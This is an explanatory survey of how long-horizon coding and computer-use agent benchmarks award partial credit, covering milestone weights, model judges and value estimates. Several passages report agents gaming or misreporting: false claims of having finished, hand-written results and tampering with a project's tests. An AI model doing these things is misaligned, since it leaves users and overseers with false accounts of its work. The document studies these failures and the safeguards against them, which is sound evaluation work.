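In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, Li and colleagues divide each of the 46 tasks into K subtasks. The grader gives subtask k a score r_k between 0 and 1, and the designers give it a weight w_k. The score for the whole attempt is the weighted average

R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

The weights are equal by default, although designers can count the final goal more heavily.

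The subtask scores come from three kinds of check. A binary check gives 1 if, for example, a web service responds on the right port, and 0 if it doesn't. A continuous check gives credit for getting close. If the agent has to reproduce a published measurement, it may get 1 for a result within a set tolerance and less as the error grows, down to 0. The third kind averages over repeated episodes, such as the levels of a game, so one lucky success earns little. In one task, the agent plays chess against a superhuman program, and its score depends on how long it survives.

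Agents do all 46 tasks through the command line, but Li and colleagues classify only seven as software and reverse engineering. The rest include scientific data analysis, games and legal work.

Agents can see a few public checks of file formats and simple examples, but these carry little weight. Most of the credit depends on hidden tests that generate harder inputs, with renamed fields, missing values or rotated images. An agent that hard-codes the answers to the public examples therefore earns little credit. The designers also require a reference solution that scores 1.0 on the full hidden tests.

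The grader runs only once, on the final state, so an agent that reaches a milestone and later undoes it gets no credit.

LongCLI-Bench, from February 2026, also grades the final state, but it gives separate scores for the share of steps completed on the new requirements and the share of steps passed on the regression tests. Feng and colleagues took the step scores from the grading script's output when a university assignment came with one. For the other tasks, they divided the requirements into subtasks by hand. Each task took an average of 40 hours to create, which helps explain why there are only 20.

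### What the score adds to a pass rate

Li and colleagues first posted their benchmark on 9 July 2026. They counted a score of at least 0.95 as a pass. The table shows how their 782 runs scored.

| Score | Runs | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or higher | 50 | 6.4% |
| From 0.05 to just under 0.95 | 491 | 62.8% |
| Below 0.05 | 241 | 30.8% |

Pass-or-fail grading would treat the 491 runs in the middle the same as the 241 at the bottom. Ninety runs scored at least 0.75 but missed the threshold, nearly twice as many as passed. Kimi K2.6 passed no tasks, yet five of its runs scored 0.75 or higher, and one reached 0.94.

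Average scores also break the tie among the ten models with no perfect score. Across all 17 models, the rank correlation between pass rate (at 0.95) and average score was 0.74, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Li and colleagues conclude that the two measure different things, finishing a task and making sustained progress on it. That may be right, but 14 of the 17 models passed three tasks or fewer, so luck could change the ranking by pass rate even if both numbers measured the same ability.

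An average score of 0.5 could mean that an agent finished half the tasks and never started the others, or that it half-finished all of them. Reporting the pass rate as well helps distinguish these cases. Grok 4.5, the best model in the July benchmark, averaged 0.51 and passed 13 tasks, which implies that it averaged about a third of full credit on the other 33.

### The same tasks with a longer time limit

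Those scores are already out of date. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tested 15 models, none of them Claude models, on 77 tasks. GPT-6 Astra passed 37 tasks (48%) and averaged a score of 0.69, while GPT-5.6 Sol passed 32 and averaged 0.67. Across all models, 16.8% of runs passed.

The rise in the top pass rate over three months, from 28% to 48%, may not all reflect progress, because Sol's pass rate also rose between the two versions. Sol passed 7 of 46 tasks in the first version and 14 of the 47 mostly identical tasks in the second.

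Any of several changes to the test could have raised Sol's score. Li and colleagues had doubled the time limit to three hours and repaired faulty tasks and graders. The new software also checked the work whenever an agent declared itself finished, and sent the agent back if the work failed. The agent could tell from each rejection that something was still wrong, which it might not find out when working for a real user.

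The added tasks also suited the strongest models. Astra passed 24 of the 30 new tasks that ask an agent to reproduce the behaviour of an existing program, but only 13 of the 47 others. Sol passed 18 of the 30 and 14 of the 47. The evidence that Astra is better than Sol therefore comes entirely from those 30 tasks.

Partial credit is especially valuable when attempts are expensive. Running all 77 tasks once with Astra cost about $30,600. Between 83% and 99% of each model's cost went to tasks it never solved. Pass-or-fail grading would yield very little information from those runs.

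### What checks during a run reveal

In version 2.0's half-hourly checks, 267 of the 693 runs that Li and colleagues followed past the first half-hour gained more than 0.05 afterwards, and 181 gained that much after the first hour. More time would probably help an agent that is still gaining when time runs out, but not one that has stalled.

The checks also show how much a ranking depends on the time limit. Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 came fourth after three hours but would have come ninth after one. It typically needed fewer steps than Sol to solve a task (58 against 68), but each step took 141 seconds on average, against 23 for the fastest model. A score at a fixed time limit therefore depends on both an agent's ability and the speed of the computers that run it.

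In 65 runs, the agent's final score was more than 0.05 below its score at 30 or 60 minutes. Most of these runs were on games and puzzles, in which a bad move can ruin a good position. Such losses may be rarer in ordinary coding, where an agent can often restore an earlier version. As the storage example showed, a falling or flat score does not always mean that an agent has stopped making progress.

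A final check also misses agents' claims to have finished. Astra typically made its first claim after seven minutes, and it made an average of 24 on each task it failed to solve. Across all models, 92% of these claims came in runs that never passed.

Without checks during the run, a low final score doesn't show when an agent failed. An agent could build nearly everything, break the start-up code in its last edit, and score as low as one that failed early. In LongCLI-Bench, half of all runs scored below 30% on the new requirements, and Feng and colleagues concluded from this that agents mostly fail early. Their reading of 50 failed trajectories is better evidence about what went wrong. In one common pattern, the agent kept patching the code superficially and rerunning the same failing command until it ran out of steps.

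Trajectories can also supply the timing without any extra test runs. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) describes a tool that records when an agent first reads a relevant file, first edits one, has edited all of them, and first gets a check to pass. This takes little computation, but someone has to know which files are relevant.

### How weights can decide a ranking

Critics can fairly object that the weights are arbitrary. Suppose two agents attempt a task with five milestones. Agent A scores 1, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0, and agent B scores 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

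| Scoring rule | Agent A | Agent B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.70 | 0.60 | A |
| Last milestone counts double | 0.58 | 0.67 | B |
| Last milestone counts double, no credit for half-finished milestones | 0.50 | 0.33 | A |
| Pass only if every milestone is complete | 0 | 0 | Tie |

A's scores on the five milestones minus B's are +0.5, +0.5, 0, +0.5 and −1. If the first four weights are 1 and the last is w, the weighted sum of these differences is 1.5 − w, so A leads when w is below 1.5 and B leads when w is above 1.5. If A had done at least as well as B on every milestone, no set of weights could put B ahead.

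Equal weights make sense if the five milestones are separate features, but if the last one is a full run of the finished program, it should probably count for more. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) proposes weighting subtasks by how critical they are, but someone still has to judge how critical each one is.

One way to test whether a ranking depends on its weights is to recompute it with others. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analysis, reports that 11 other ways of combining its scores all gave the same leader and the same top three, and no agent moved more than two places. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which covers investment-banking work, weights its criteria 1, 3, 5 or 10 by importance. Its ranking stayed fairly stable when those weights were squared to 1, 9, 25 and 100.

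*A2Z GameSpec-Bench* (2026) has coding agents build games from design documents, then grades the games by inspecting the source code, replaying set scenarios and playtesting. In 34 of the 36 possible pairs of agents, the same agent ranks higher under any weights that give each method at least half its usual share. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the replays, 56.1 to 51.6, but lower on the other two methods, so putting enough weight on the replays puts it ahead.

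Rankings are less stable when a few items carry most of the weight. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined SWE-fficiency, a benchmark in which agents make existing programs faster. Its scoring rule penalises small speed-ups so heavily that each system's ten worst tasks, out of 498, accounted for 58.5% to 82.8% of the weight in its score. When they limited the penalty, six of eight systems changed rank and 8 of the 28 head-to-head comparisons reversed. These weights apply to whole tasks, but weights on milestones could have the same effect.

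So the objection matters mainly when agents have different strengths or a few items dominate the score. Benchmark developers can make this easier to check by publishing the score for each milestone, so readers can apply their own weights.

### Easy milestones

Suppose a share e of the weight goes to checks that every agent passes. An agent that scores s on the remaining checks then gets e + (1 − e)s overall. If e is 0.5, agents that score 0.2 and 0.4 on the remaining checks get 0.6 and 0.7 overall. The ranking is unchanged, but both agents seem to have done most of the work, and the gap between them has halved.

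In LongCLI-Bench, every agent averaged more than 98% on the regression steps, but agents passed the full set of regression tests in only 70% to 88% of runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest pass rate on those tests but completed the smallest share of the new requirements. Feng and colleagues suggest that it broke less because it changed less. Averaging the step scores for regression and new requirements would have given at least 50% to an agent that did nothing and 75% to Claude Opus 4.6, which did best on the new requirements.

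The obvious safeguard is to grade an attempt that does no work. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this for 100 coding tasks written by practising engineers. They accept a task only if its grader gives 1 to the reference solution and 0 to both the untouched code and a change that adds only a comment. For 42 of the tasks, they also wrote lazy or empty solutions that had to score low. This second test is useful because a grader that gives 0 for no work can still give too much credit for trivial work.

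The same question applies to the new tasks in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the agent sees six examples of a program's behaviour and has to write a program that also matches three hidden ones. The models averaged 0.221 under pass-or-fail grading but 0.653 on a six-stage scale of partial credit. Li and colleagues take the gap as evidence that pass-or-fail grading discards a lot of real progress. It probably does, but the gap would also be large if the first few stages were easy. Grading a deliberately minimal program on the same scale would show how much of the 0.653 an agent can get with little effort.

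In the first version of the benchmark, by contrast, nearly a third of runs scored below 0.05, so at least some of its tasks offered very little easy credit.

### One fault and many failed checks

In the storage example, 158 tests began to pass once logging in worked again. A score based on the number of passing tests would count the missing login as 158 separate faults. Milestones can reduce this problem by grouping checks that depend on the same part of the program.

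*SaaSBench* (2026), in which agents build business software, groups its checks into chains. A chain that tests something critical, such as access permissions, stops at the first failure and earns either all of its points or none. A chain that tests a routine workflow, such as creating, reading, updating and deleting a record, runs to the end and earns points in proportion to the steps that pass.

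Grouping limits how many points one fault can remove, but the checks still depend on each other. If an agent's program can't create a record, it may have nothing to read, update or delete, and the whole chain fails. If only deletion is broken, the agent loses a quarter of the points. Either fault might be a one-line bug. If logging in fails, so does every chain that begins with a login.

A grader could supply a working login and then test everything else, but only if the designers specified in advance how the login connects to the rest of the program.

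### Do milestones penalise other routes?

Checks on the final state avoid much of this problem because they ignore how the agent reached it. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, has an average of 27 checkpoints per task. It compares the final state with all of them, in no particular order, so that agents can solve the task in different ways. Vrdoljak and colleagues mostly test what a program does through its public interface. For 35 of their 100 tasks, they also wrote alternative valid solutions and confirmed that the grader accepted them. This directly addresses the objection, although a few alternatives cannot cover every good solution.

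The argument works best when agents finish. In the first version of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, about 79% of failed attempts ended because time ran out while the agent was still working, so their "final" state was an intermediate one. If time had run out halfway through the storage example, the cautious engineer would have scored far higher than the agent that deleted the old code first, and the score would have depended on the route.

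### What is a score of 0.9 worth?

A program that meets 90% of its requirements may still be useless, like the data migration with five bad stages. Vrdoljak and colleagues try to account for this with two extra scoring rules. Failing an essential requirement, or "blocker", caps the score at a level such as 0.60. Failing a "gate", for example by altering the project's own tests, sets the score to zero.

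In 3,495 runs of seven models, blockers capped 7.8% of scores and gates set another 2.3% to zero. Without these rules, the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, would have gained 3.7 percentage points, and the ranking would not have changed. The effect on a single task can be much larger. On a task about cancelling background jobs, Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero on every run, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored less than half as much overall, averaged 75.6%.

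Even with these rules, the average score is a poor guide to how often an agent delivers finished work. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% but got full credit on only 26.6% of runs. A score capped at 0.60 still raises the average considerably, even though a maintainer would reject the change by the designers' standard. The average is more useful to someone who plans to finish the job by hand, provided they can tell which parts work.

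A pass threshold below 1 can count unfinished work as a pass. In the July benchmark, only about half of the 50 runs that scored at least 0.95 had a perfect score. The same threshold can also be stricter on some tasks than on others. If all the checks are binary and equally weighted, an agent that fails one check scores 0.95 on a task with 20 checks but 0.90 on a task with 10. If the checks are continuous, a score of 0.95 may only mean that a program is slightly slower than its target, which many users would accept.

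A near-miss that no user wants could still help measure progress if models tend to nearly solve a task some time before they fully solve it. Li and colleagues expect this pattern, but a single round of results cannot show it.

Flaws in the benchmark can also cause near-misses. Seven models stopped work on the same legal task with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. Li and colleagues blame the agents for not checking their work, which is plausible. But because the seven scores are so close, the instructions may also have left out something that the hidden checks require. We can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

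## Can a language model judge the steps?

Somebody would have to read the records of seven models' attempts at that legal task to find out why they stopped at nearly the same score. A model judge, a language model that grades another model's work, can read far more of these records than people can. It can also read half-finished code that no test can run. Current judges are fairly good at deciding whether an agent has reached a clearly stated milestone. They are much worse at deciding whether a single action helped, and their mistakes can favour one agent over another.

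### Actions, milestones and whole attempts

A language model could judge the agent that moved the invoicing program's records into a database in three ways. It could decide whether a single action, such as deleting the old storage code, brought the agent closer to its goal. It could check a milestone, such as whether the program now keeps its customers in the database. Or it could read the whole attempt and score it out of ten.

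For milestones, the designers need a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. The grading software sends the judge a prompt containing the task, one or more criteria, and evidence, which may be the trajectory, the files the agent left behind, or both. The judge returns a verdict on each criterion, often with a short reason, and an ordinary program combines the verdicts into a score.

A judge can also link its verdicts to particular steps. *DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses these links to train agents. Its judge marks each criterion as passed, failed or not applicable, and cites the steps responsible. An attempt with p passes and f fails scores (p − f)/(p + f), so six passes and two fails give 0.5. Each step's score is the share of passes among the criteria that cite it, so a step cited for three passes and one fail gets 0.75. Training gives that step more of the credit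 when the attempt as a whole did well.

They trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps. Its success rate on the standard test tasks rose from 69.4% to 85.3%. The rate reached 82.1% without the step citations and 80.0% when the reward was based on whether the tests passed, so the citations seem to carry some useful information. But with a fixed rubric, they made almost no difference (81.9% against 81.1%). A gain in training also doesn't show that any particular citation was right.

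This scheme would not work for comparing models. The judge writes new criteria for each group of attempts, and the software drops any criterion that no attempt in the group failed, so a score of 0.5 may mean quite different things in different groups.

### Two earlier designs

In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built a judge that is itself an agent. They tested it on DevAI, a set of 55 small AI-development tasks with 365 requirements. Some requirements depend on others; for example, a chart can't be right until the program has loaded the data. Three coding agents, all running on GPT-4o, attempted the tasks. Three experts graded the results separately and then debated until they reached a consensus, which took 86.5 hours in total. Before the debate, pairs of experts disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the requirements.

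The agent judge maps the project's files, finds and opens the ones a requirement refers to, and decides whether the agent being graded met the requirement. It agreed with the experts' consensus on 84% to 92% of requirements, depending on the agent being graded and on whether the judge also had the trajectory. A plain model judge, which could not search the files, agreed on 60% to 84%. The experts' own first grades matched the consensus 85% to 89% of the time on average, even though the experts helped form it. The agent judge took about two hours and cost $31.

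*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch and graded them with tree-shaped rubrics. The requirement at the top of each tree is that the agent has reproduced the paper's main contributions. This is split into narrower and narrower requirements, until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 of these smallest requirements, called leaves. The judge scores each leaf 1 or 0, and every higher requirement gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it.

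Some leaves cover whether the code looks correct, some whether it ran, and some whether the results match the paper. Before grading, the benchmark runs the agent's code again on a fresh machine. For leaves about results, the judge gets the output of that run but not the source code.

Starace and colleagues checked the judge against hand-graded attempts at five papers. It agreed with the human graders on 83% of leaves, compared with 48% for random guessing. Grading one attempt cost about $66, whereas an expert would need tens of hours. This made it practical to grade unfinished work. They scored one model, OpenAI's o1, at five points during a 36-hour run and found that it made most of its progress in the first hour.

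A verdict that code looks correct is only weak evidence that the code works. A cheaper version of the benchmark grades only the leaves about code and never runs anything, and o1's scores on it correlated at only 0.48 with its scores on the full benchmark.

### Checklists that quote the task

Each PaperBench rubric took several weeks to write and needed the help of one of the paper's authors. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (Qin, Yin and Wang, August 2026) has a model write the checklist under rules that people set once. The model sees the task's instructions and its official tests, but no attempts and no reference solution. Every item must quote the instructions word for word, and a program rejects any item whose quotation it can't find there. For the 87 tasks of SkillsBench, a benchmark for agents that use tools, the model wrote 713 items, typically about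 eight per task. The official tests already covered 82% of them.

A different model then reads the record of one attempt and answers yes, no or abstain for each item. File contents and tool outputs that appear in the record count as evidence, but the agent's own claims do not. The judge abstains when the record doesn't settle the question, and the score is

number of yes verdicts / (number of yes verdicts + number of no verdicts).

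Leaving out the abstentions avoids penalizing an agent for gaps in its record, but it can distort comparisons. An agent with four yes verdicts, one no and five abstentions scores 0.8. An agent with seven yes verdicts and three no verdicts scores 0.7, even though the judge found that it met more requirements. Qin and colleagues therefore also report the share of items that the judge could decide.

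They applied the method to 4,455 attempts and compared the scores with the official results. A randomly chosen passing attempt outscored a randomly chosen failing one 69% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% for random scoring. When the same judge gave each attempt a single overall score, the figure was 62%. On the attempts that both methods scored, the checklist's advantage was 5.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.2 to 11.8, so the true advantage could be close to zero.

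Five people also compared attempts at each of 12 tasks, 96 attempts in total. The table shows how often each way of using the judge agreed with their preferences.

| What the judge uses | Agreement with people's preferences |
|---|---|
| Checklist with quotations and links to tests | 73% |
| Checklist written by a model without those rules | 69% |
| One mark for the whole attempt | 61% |
| The same five questions for every task | 57% |

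The quotations and links to tests may add only a little. Tailoring the questions to the task seems to matter more, since five general questions did no better than a single score. These differences are small for a sample of 96 attempts, and the methods could not all rank the same pairs.

The checklist can be informative on tasks where the record shows most of the work. In one command-line task from the benchmark Terminal-Bench, the agent had to build a Python package and serve it from a package index. In a failed attempt, the agent got the name, version, import and function right but never built an installable package or started the server, so the attempt scored four out of six. Across 69 pairs of attempts from Terminal-Bench, the passing attempt scored higher than the failed one in 40, lower in two and the same in 27.

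The method did much worse on SWE-bench Verified. Qin and colleagues took one successful and one unsuccessful attempt at each of 100 bugs. Of the 74 pairs with enough evidence to score, 58 tied. The judge abstained on 42% of all items. For a bug in Sphinx, a documentation tool, both attempts met all three items drawn from the bug report, and only the official tests distinguished them.

### Guides written by experts

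Some work has no official tests. *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, March 2026) has agents turn 33 designs from the design program Figma into working web pages. In a separate set of tasks, agents write code to produce 183 chapters of teaching material, such as animations and narrated videos. For the web pages, four experienced engineers wrote a guide to doing the job well, and its stages became criteria that a judge can check in the record. One criterion is whether the agent saved the design's colours and fonts in a file before building the page's components.

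Three judges from different companies (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2) graded the same 92 runs. Their agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. It was 0.46 with eight criteria written by a model and 0.60 with four written by the engineers. The engineers' guide probably helped, but having half as many criteria may have helped too. Nearly all of the rise came from the Gemini judge moving closer to the other two, whose agreement with each other barely changed, from 0.63 to 0.64.

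Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. When one expert rated the finished web pages, the kappa between the expert and the judges on individual runs was 0.08 for page quality and 0.06 for process quality. The process comparison is unfair because the expert saw only the pages, while the process judges had read the records. The low agreement on page quality is more concerning because the expert and that judge were both assessing the finished page. The expert and the judges agreed more on average scores, and both ranked Google's agent below Anthropic's and OpenAI's. With enough runs, these judges may be able to rank agents, but a single grade from them is weak evidence of quality.

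The agents also receive the guide before they start, so the process score partly measures how closely they follow it. An agent that built an excellent page in a different order would lose points. Anthropic's guide warns that checks for a fixed sequence of actions are brittle in this way.

### What counts as a good step?

The best evidence on judging single actions comes from outside coding, from agents that click and type in ordinary desktop programs. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) presents 67,264 human labels on agents' steps in 305 computer-use tasks, and divides each task into about nine subgoals on average. The labeling took more than 5,000 hours. The table shows how well an independent human reviewer and the best model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, matched the labels, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match.

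| Question about each step | Human reviewer | Best judge |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent working on? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is that subgoal possible here? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Did the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Did the step complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The judge nearly matches people at judging whether the agent has reached a milestone, but falls well short of them at judging whether a step helped. That supports grading milestones rather than actions, though the result may not carry over to coding, because a screenshot often shows that a subgoal is finished but may not show a fault in a program.

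Part of the gap may come from the definition of progress. Under the human annotators' detailed rules, a step made progress only if it produced an observable change towards the subgoal, and checking finished work usually did not count. The published prompt for the judge does not include those rules, so the judge only has to decide whether the subgoal is "being progressed towards". Wang and colleagues give the example of an edit that adds a feature but introduces a bug, where a judge could reasonably answer yes or no. An obvious test would be to give the judge the annotators' rules.

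Longer reasoning helped the judge with some questions and hurt it with others. From the lowest reasoning setting to the highest, its score on progress rose from 65.2 to 74.7, but its score on whether a subgoal was possible fell from 65.9 to 61.9. People marked 15.3% of the attempted subgoals as impossible, while the judge marked 9.7% with no reasoning and 5.1% at the highest setting.

Criteria about visible events seem to reduce the problem. In the web-page tasks, Gupta and Chandwani's three judges agreed most on whether the agent had checked that its page built correctly (a kappa of 0.67) and least on how well it had organised the page's components (0.34).

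### The agent's own account

Zeng and colleagues found that agents often report success when they have failed. A judge that took these reports as true would overrate any agent that makes them confidently.

Designers can tell the judge to ignore the agent's claims, as Qin and colleagues do. To test whether their judge's verdicts depended on the evidence, they took 218 items that had received a yes and replaced the decisive evidence in the record with a plausible but wrong value. The judge changed its verdict to no for 73.5% of them, abstained on 4.6%, and still answered yes for the remaining 22%. Its verdicts therefore mostly follow the evidence, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of the rule about claims, because it didn't include a judge without that rule.

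Rerunning the code, as PaperBench does, is a stronger safeguard, because a fresh run won't reproduce numbers that an agent wrote into a results file by hand. But the PaperBench judge still reads the agent's own documentation for every kind of leaf, and Starace and colleagues call for testing the judge with submissions designed to fool it.

### Missing evidence

A judge can also go wrong because it never sees the relevant part of the work. An attempt at a PaperBench task is often too long for the judge to read in full, so the judge ranks the files by relevance and is then shown only the top ten. If a requirement depends on a file outside those ten, the judge has to grade it without seeing that file.

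A language model judges steps much better when it can search the project well. Zhuge and colleagues built up their judge one part at a time and measured its agreement with the experts on one agent's work. It agreed on 65% of requirements when it only answered questions, 76% when it also had a map of the project, 82% when it could also read files, and 90% when it could also locate the files a requirement referred to. Letting it remember its earlier verdicts made it worse, because one mistake led to others. These projects had only hundreds of lines of code, though, and a search that works on them may miss more in the much larger programs of long coding tasks.

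Wang and colleagues took the opposite approach. Asking about every step and subgoal separately would take about 500 requests for a typical attempt, so they gave the judge the whole record, sometimes with hundreds of screenshots, in a single request. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could handle requests that large, which left the benchmark dependent on one company's judges.

Searching the record more thoroughly doesn't help a judge when the evidence isn't there. In Qin and colleagues' study, people who read the records gave an average of 8.9 out of 10 to attempts that passed the official tests and 7.9 to attempts that failed. In one attempt at a spreadsheet task, the record supported all nine checklist items, but the saved file failed the official test. Qin and colleagues add the official result as another checklist item in such cases, which lowers that attempt's score from 1.0 to 0.9. For coding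 tasks, the obvious remedy is to run tests wherever the code will run and use the judge only for what the tests can't check.

### Do judges favour similar models?

There are some signs that a language model judge favors work produced by the same model, but no clear proof. On the teaching materials in LH-Bench, human experts preferred the work of Google's agent in 34% of comparisons, while a judge running the same Gemini model preferred it in 48%. The judge and the experts preferred the work of OpenAI's agent at almost the same rate (33% and 34%). Gupta and Chandwani suspect that the judge gave too much weight to polish and too little to accuracy. That could be the whole explanation, or a Gemini judge may favor the kind of polish that a Gemini agent produces. With only one judge, we can't tell which explanation is right.

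The results are more mixed on the web-page tasks, which used three process judges. On a five-point scale, the Claude judge scored Anthropic's agent 0.26 higher than OpenAI's, and the Gemini judge scored them equally. The GPT judge, itself an OpenAI model, also scored Anthropic's agent higher, by 0.10.

Wang and colleagues were reassured that their GPT-5.6 Sol judge ranked four Claude models above itself on the share of tasks completed. But a judge can inflate its own score without ranking itself first. In the same judge's results, the three GPT-5.6 models completed the largest share of possible subgoals, about 93%, compared with 91% for the best Claude model. That ranking may be correct, but people would have to grade the same attempts to check it.

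Averaging the scores of judges from several companies should reduce any favouritism, since a bias in one of three judges counts for only a third as much. It won't remove a preference that all three share, such as one for tidy formatting. Comparing the judge with people separately for each agent is more informative, and this comparison revealed the gap on the Gemini agent's teaching materials.

Even without favouritism, the choice of judge affects the scores. When Qin and colleagues replaced GPT-5.4-mini with Claude Haiku 4.5, the two judges' scores had a rank correlation of only 0.62, whereas repeated runs with the same judge agreed closely. Benchmark maintainers who change the judge between years therefore have to regrade the old attempts before they can report a trend.

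### How high agreement can hide a wrong ranking

Suppose a judge gets 17% of its verdicts wrong, about the error rate in PaperBench, and is equally likely to err whether the right answer is yes or no. An agent that meets 20% of the requirements will appear to meet

0.20 × 0.83 + 0.80 × 0.17 = 30%

of them. By the same calculation, an agent that meets 40% will appear to meet 43%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 13, but the better agent still leads. Mistakes like these make a benchmark less sensitive without changing the order of the agents.

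The ranking of agents can change when the judge makes more mistakes on one agent's work than on another's, as happened with the plain model judge on DevAI. The table uses the results in which the judge did not see the trajectories, and it counts each requirement separately, ignoring dependencies.

| Agent | Requirements met, according to the experts | Requirements met, according to the judge | Agreement |
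|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 22% | 19% | 84% |
| GPT-Pilot | 45% | 13% | 65% |
| OpenHands | 43% | 11% | 60% |

The judge ranked MetaGPT first, although the experts had ranked it a distant last. Yet the judge agreed with the experts most on MetaGPT's work, because it answered no to nearly everything and that was usually right for the weakest agent. The figures in the table imply that the judge missed about 42% of the requirements MetaGPT had met, 75% of those GPT-Pilot had met, and 83% of those OpenHands had met. MetaGPT saved an average of 11 lines of code per task, compared with 97 for OpenHands and 273 for GPT-Pilot, so there may have been less for the judge to overlook.

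The agent judge ranked the agents in the right order under the same conditions, with at least 84% agreement for every agent. But it credited GPT-Pilot with 53% of the requirements and OpenHands with 43%, inflating a two-point difference to ten points. The average agreement, about 88%, doesn't show this error. Evaluators could reveal it by reporting, for each agent, how often the judge misses completed work and how often it credits work that wasn't done.

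The same kind of error could distort a measured trend. If newer models write longer programs, a judge that misses more completed work in longer programs will understate their progress. The judge will overstate it if newer models write more convincing reports and it accepts the claims in them.

### Limiting the judge's share of the score

Designers can also give the judge less to decide. *OSWorld 2.0*, the June 2026 computer-use benchmark, checks results with ordinary programs wherever possible and uses a judge for questions such as whether an edited image meets the visual requirements. Judges decide 11.53% of the total score and never more than half the score on a single task.

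The judge models answer yes-or-no questions from a checklist. Before using a judge prompt, the designers test it on correct results and on wrong results that look similar. They accept the prompt only if every supported judge model is consistently accurate. In a further check on 20 tasks, four judge models agreed with human labels on 93.0% to 98.5% of the judged items. The models did better on text than on images, and two were sometimes stricter than the human graders.

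The least accurate judge was wrong on 6.4% of the points it graded. If that rate held across the whole benchmark and every mistake favoured the same agent, that agent would gain about 0.7 points out of 100. However, the benchmark's main measure is the share of tasks an agent completes in full, and a single wrong verdict can turn a completed task into a failure.

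## Can a step be graded by the chance of success that follows it?

An evaluator can test whether a step helped by having an agent continue from the code before the step and from the code after it, then comparing how often the agent finishes the task in each case. This is more direct than having a model judge the step. It works even when the unfinished code can't run, and nobody has to choose milestones in advance.

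The chance of finishing from an intermediate state s is called its value:

V(s) = P(success | s)

The credit for a step from state s to state s′ is V(s′) − V(s), which is negative if the step made success less likely.

The value depends on which agent continues the work. The table shows invented values for two agents that might take over at different points in the earlier example of moving an invoicing program's records into a database.

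| State | Tests passing | Value if a strong agent continues | Value if a weak agent continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Database code written | 100% | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Old storage code deleted | 3% | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Customers and invoices moved | 6% | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Logging in works again | 85% | 0.95 | 0.60 |

If the strong agent continues, every stage earns some credit, including the two after which nearly all the tests fail. If the weak agent continues, deleting the old code loses 0.20, because that agent usually can't rebuild what is missing. So whether the deletion was a good step depends on which agent finishes the job.

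If the agent that took a step also continues from it, the credits can't be used to compare agents. The value of a state is already an average over everything that agent might do next, so its credits average zero over many attempts, however good or bad the agent is. Evaluators would need one fixed agent to continue everyone's work. Even then, the credits in a finished attempt add up to 1 − V(start) if it succeeds and −V(start) if it fails, so the average total ranks agents exactly as their pass rates do. The values do add information about which steps mattered, and about attempts that ran out of time.

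A state also includes more than the files. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, count the agent's conversation and the tool outputs it has seen as part of the state. *Returning to Development States* (2026) describes a system that restores the whole machine from a snapshot but gives the new agent a fresh context. The same files could have different values under these two definitions. For example, an agent that has confused an old request with the current one, as some did in the study by Shastry and colleagues, might do better with a fresh context.

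### Estimating the value by repeated continuation

To estimate V(s), an evaluator saves the state, runs the agent from it n times, and counts the share of runs that succeed. The standard error of the estimate is

√(V(1 − V)/n).

If the true chance of success from a state is 0.5, an estimate based on 16 continuations has a standard error of 0.125. Suppose a step raises the true chance from 0.5 to 0.6. With 16 continuations from the state before the step and 16 from the state after it, the step would appear to lower the chance of success nearly a quarter of the time. The evaluator would need about 200 continuations from each state for the difference of 0.1 to be twice its standard error.

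Grading an attempt at 20 points, with 16 continuations from each, takes 320 continuations. If the points are evenly spaced, each continuation lasts about half an attempt on average, so they add up to about 160 full attempts. Under the three-hour limit that Li and colleagues set in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, that could take 480 hours of agent time. GPT-6 Astra's average cost on that benchmark is roughly $400 per attempt, so grading one attempt at one task would cost about $64,000, or about $800,000 with 200 continuations per point.

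Saving and restoring the machine also takes time. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that some training methods start new attempts from the middle of earlier ones, and that the time needed to copy the agent's environment directly limits how fast these methods can train.

On the hardest tasks, every continuation may fail. If all 16 continuations from a step fail, its true chance of success could still be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. If all 320 continuations fail, the evaluator learns very little about which steps helped.

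Training can work with far fewer continuations. Li, Wang and colleagues pick up to four steps in each attempt, favouring those where the model was unsure what to do and those that changed files. They restore the state before each chosen step, have the model take a different action, and let it continue to the end once. The credit for the original action is the original result (1 or 0) minus the new result.

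Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, solved 41.7% of SWE-bench Verified after training with this method on 24,000 attempts, compared with 36.4% after training on final results alone. The extra runs raised the computing time from 188 to 321 processor-hours. But training on final results alone still reached only 36.7% when given the same amount of time on the same hardware.

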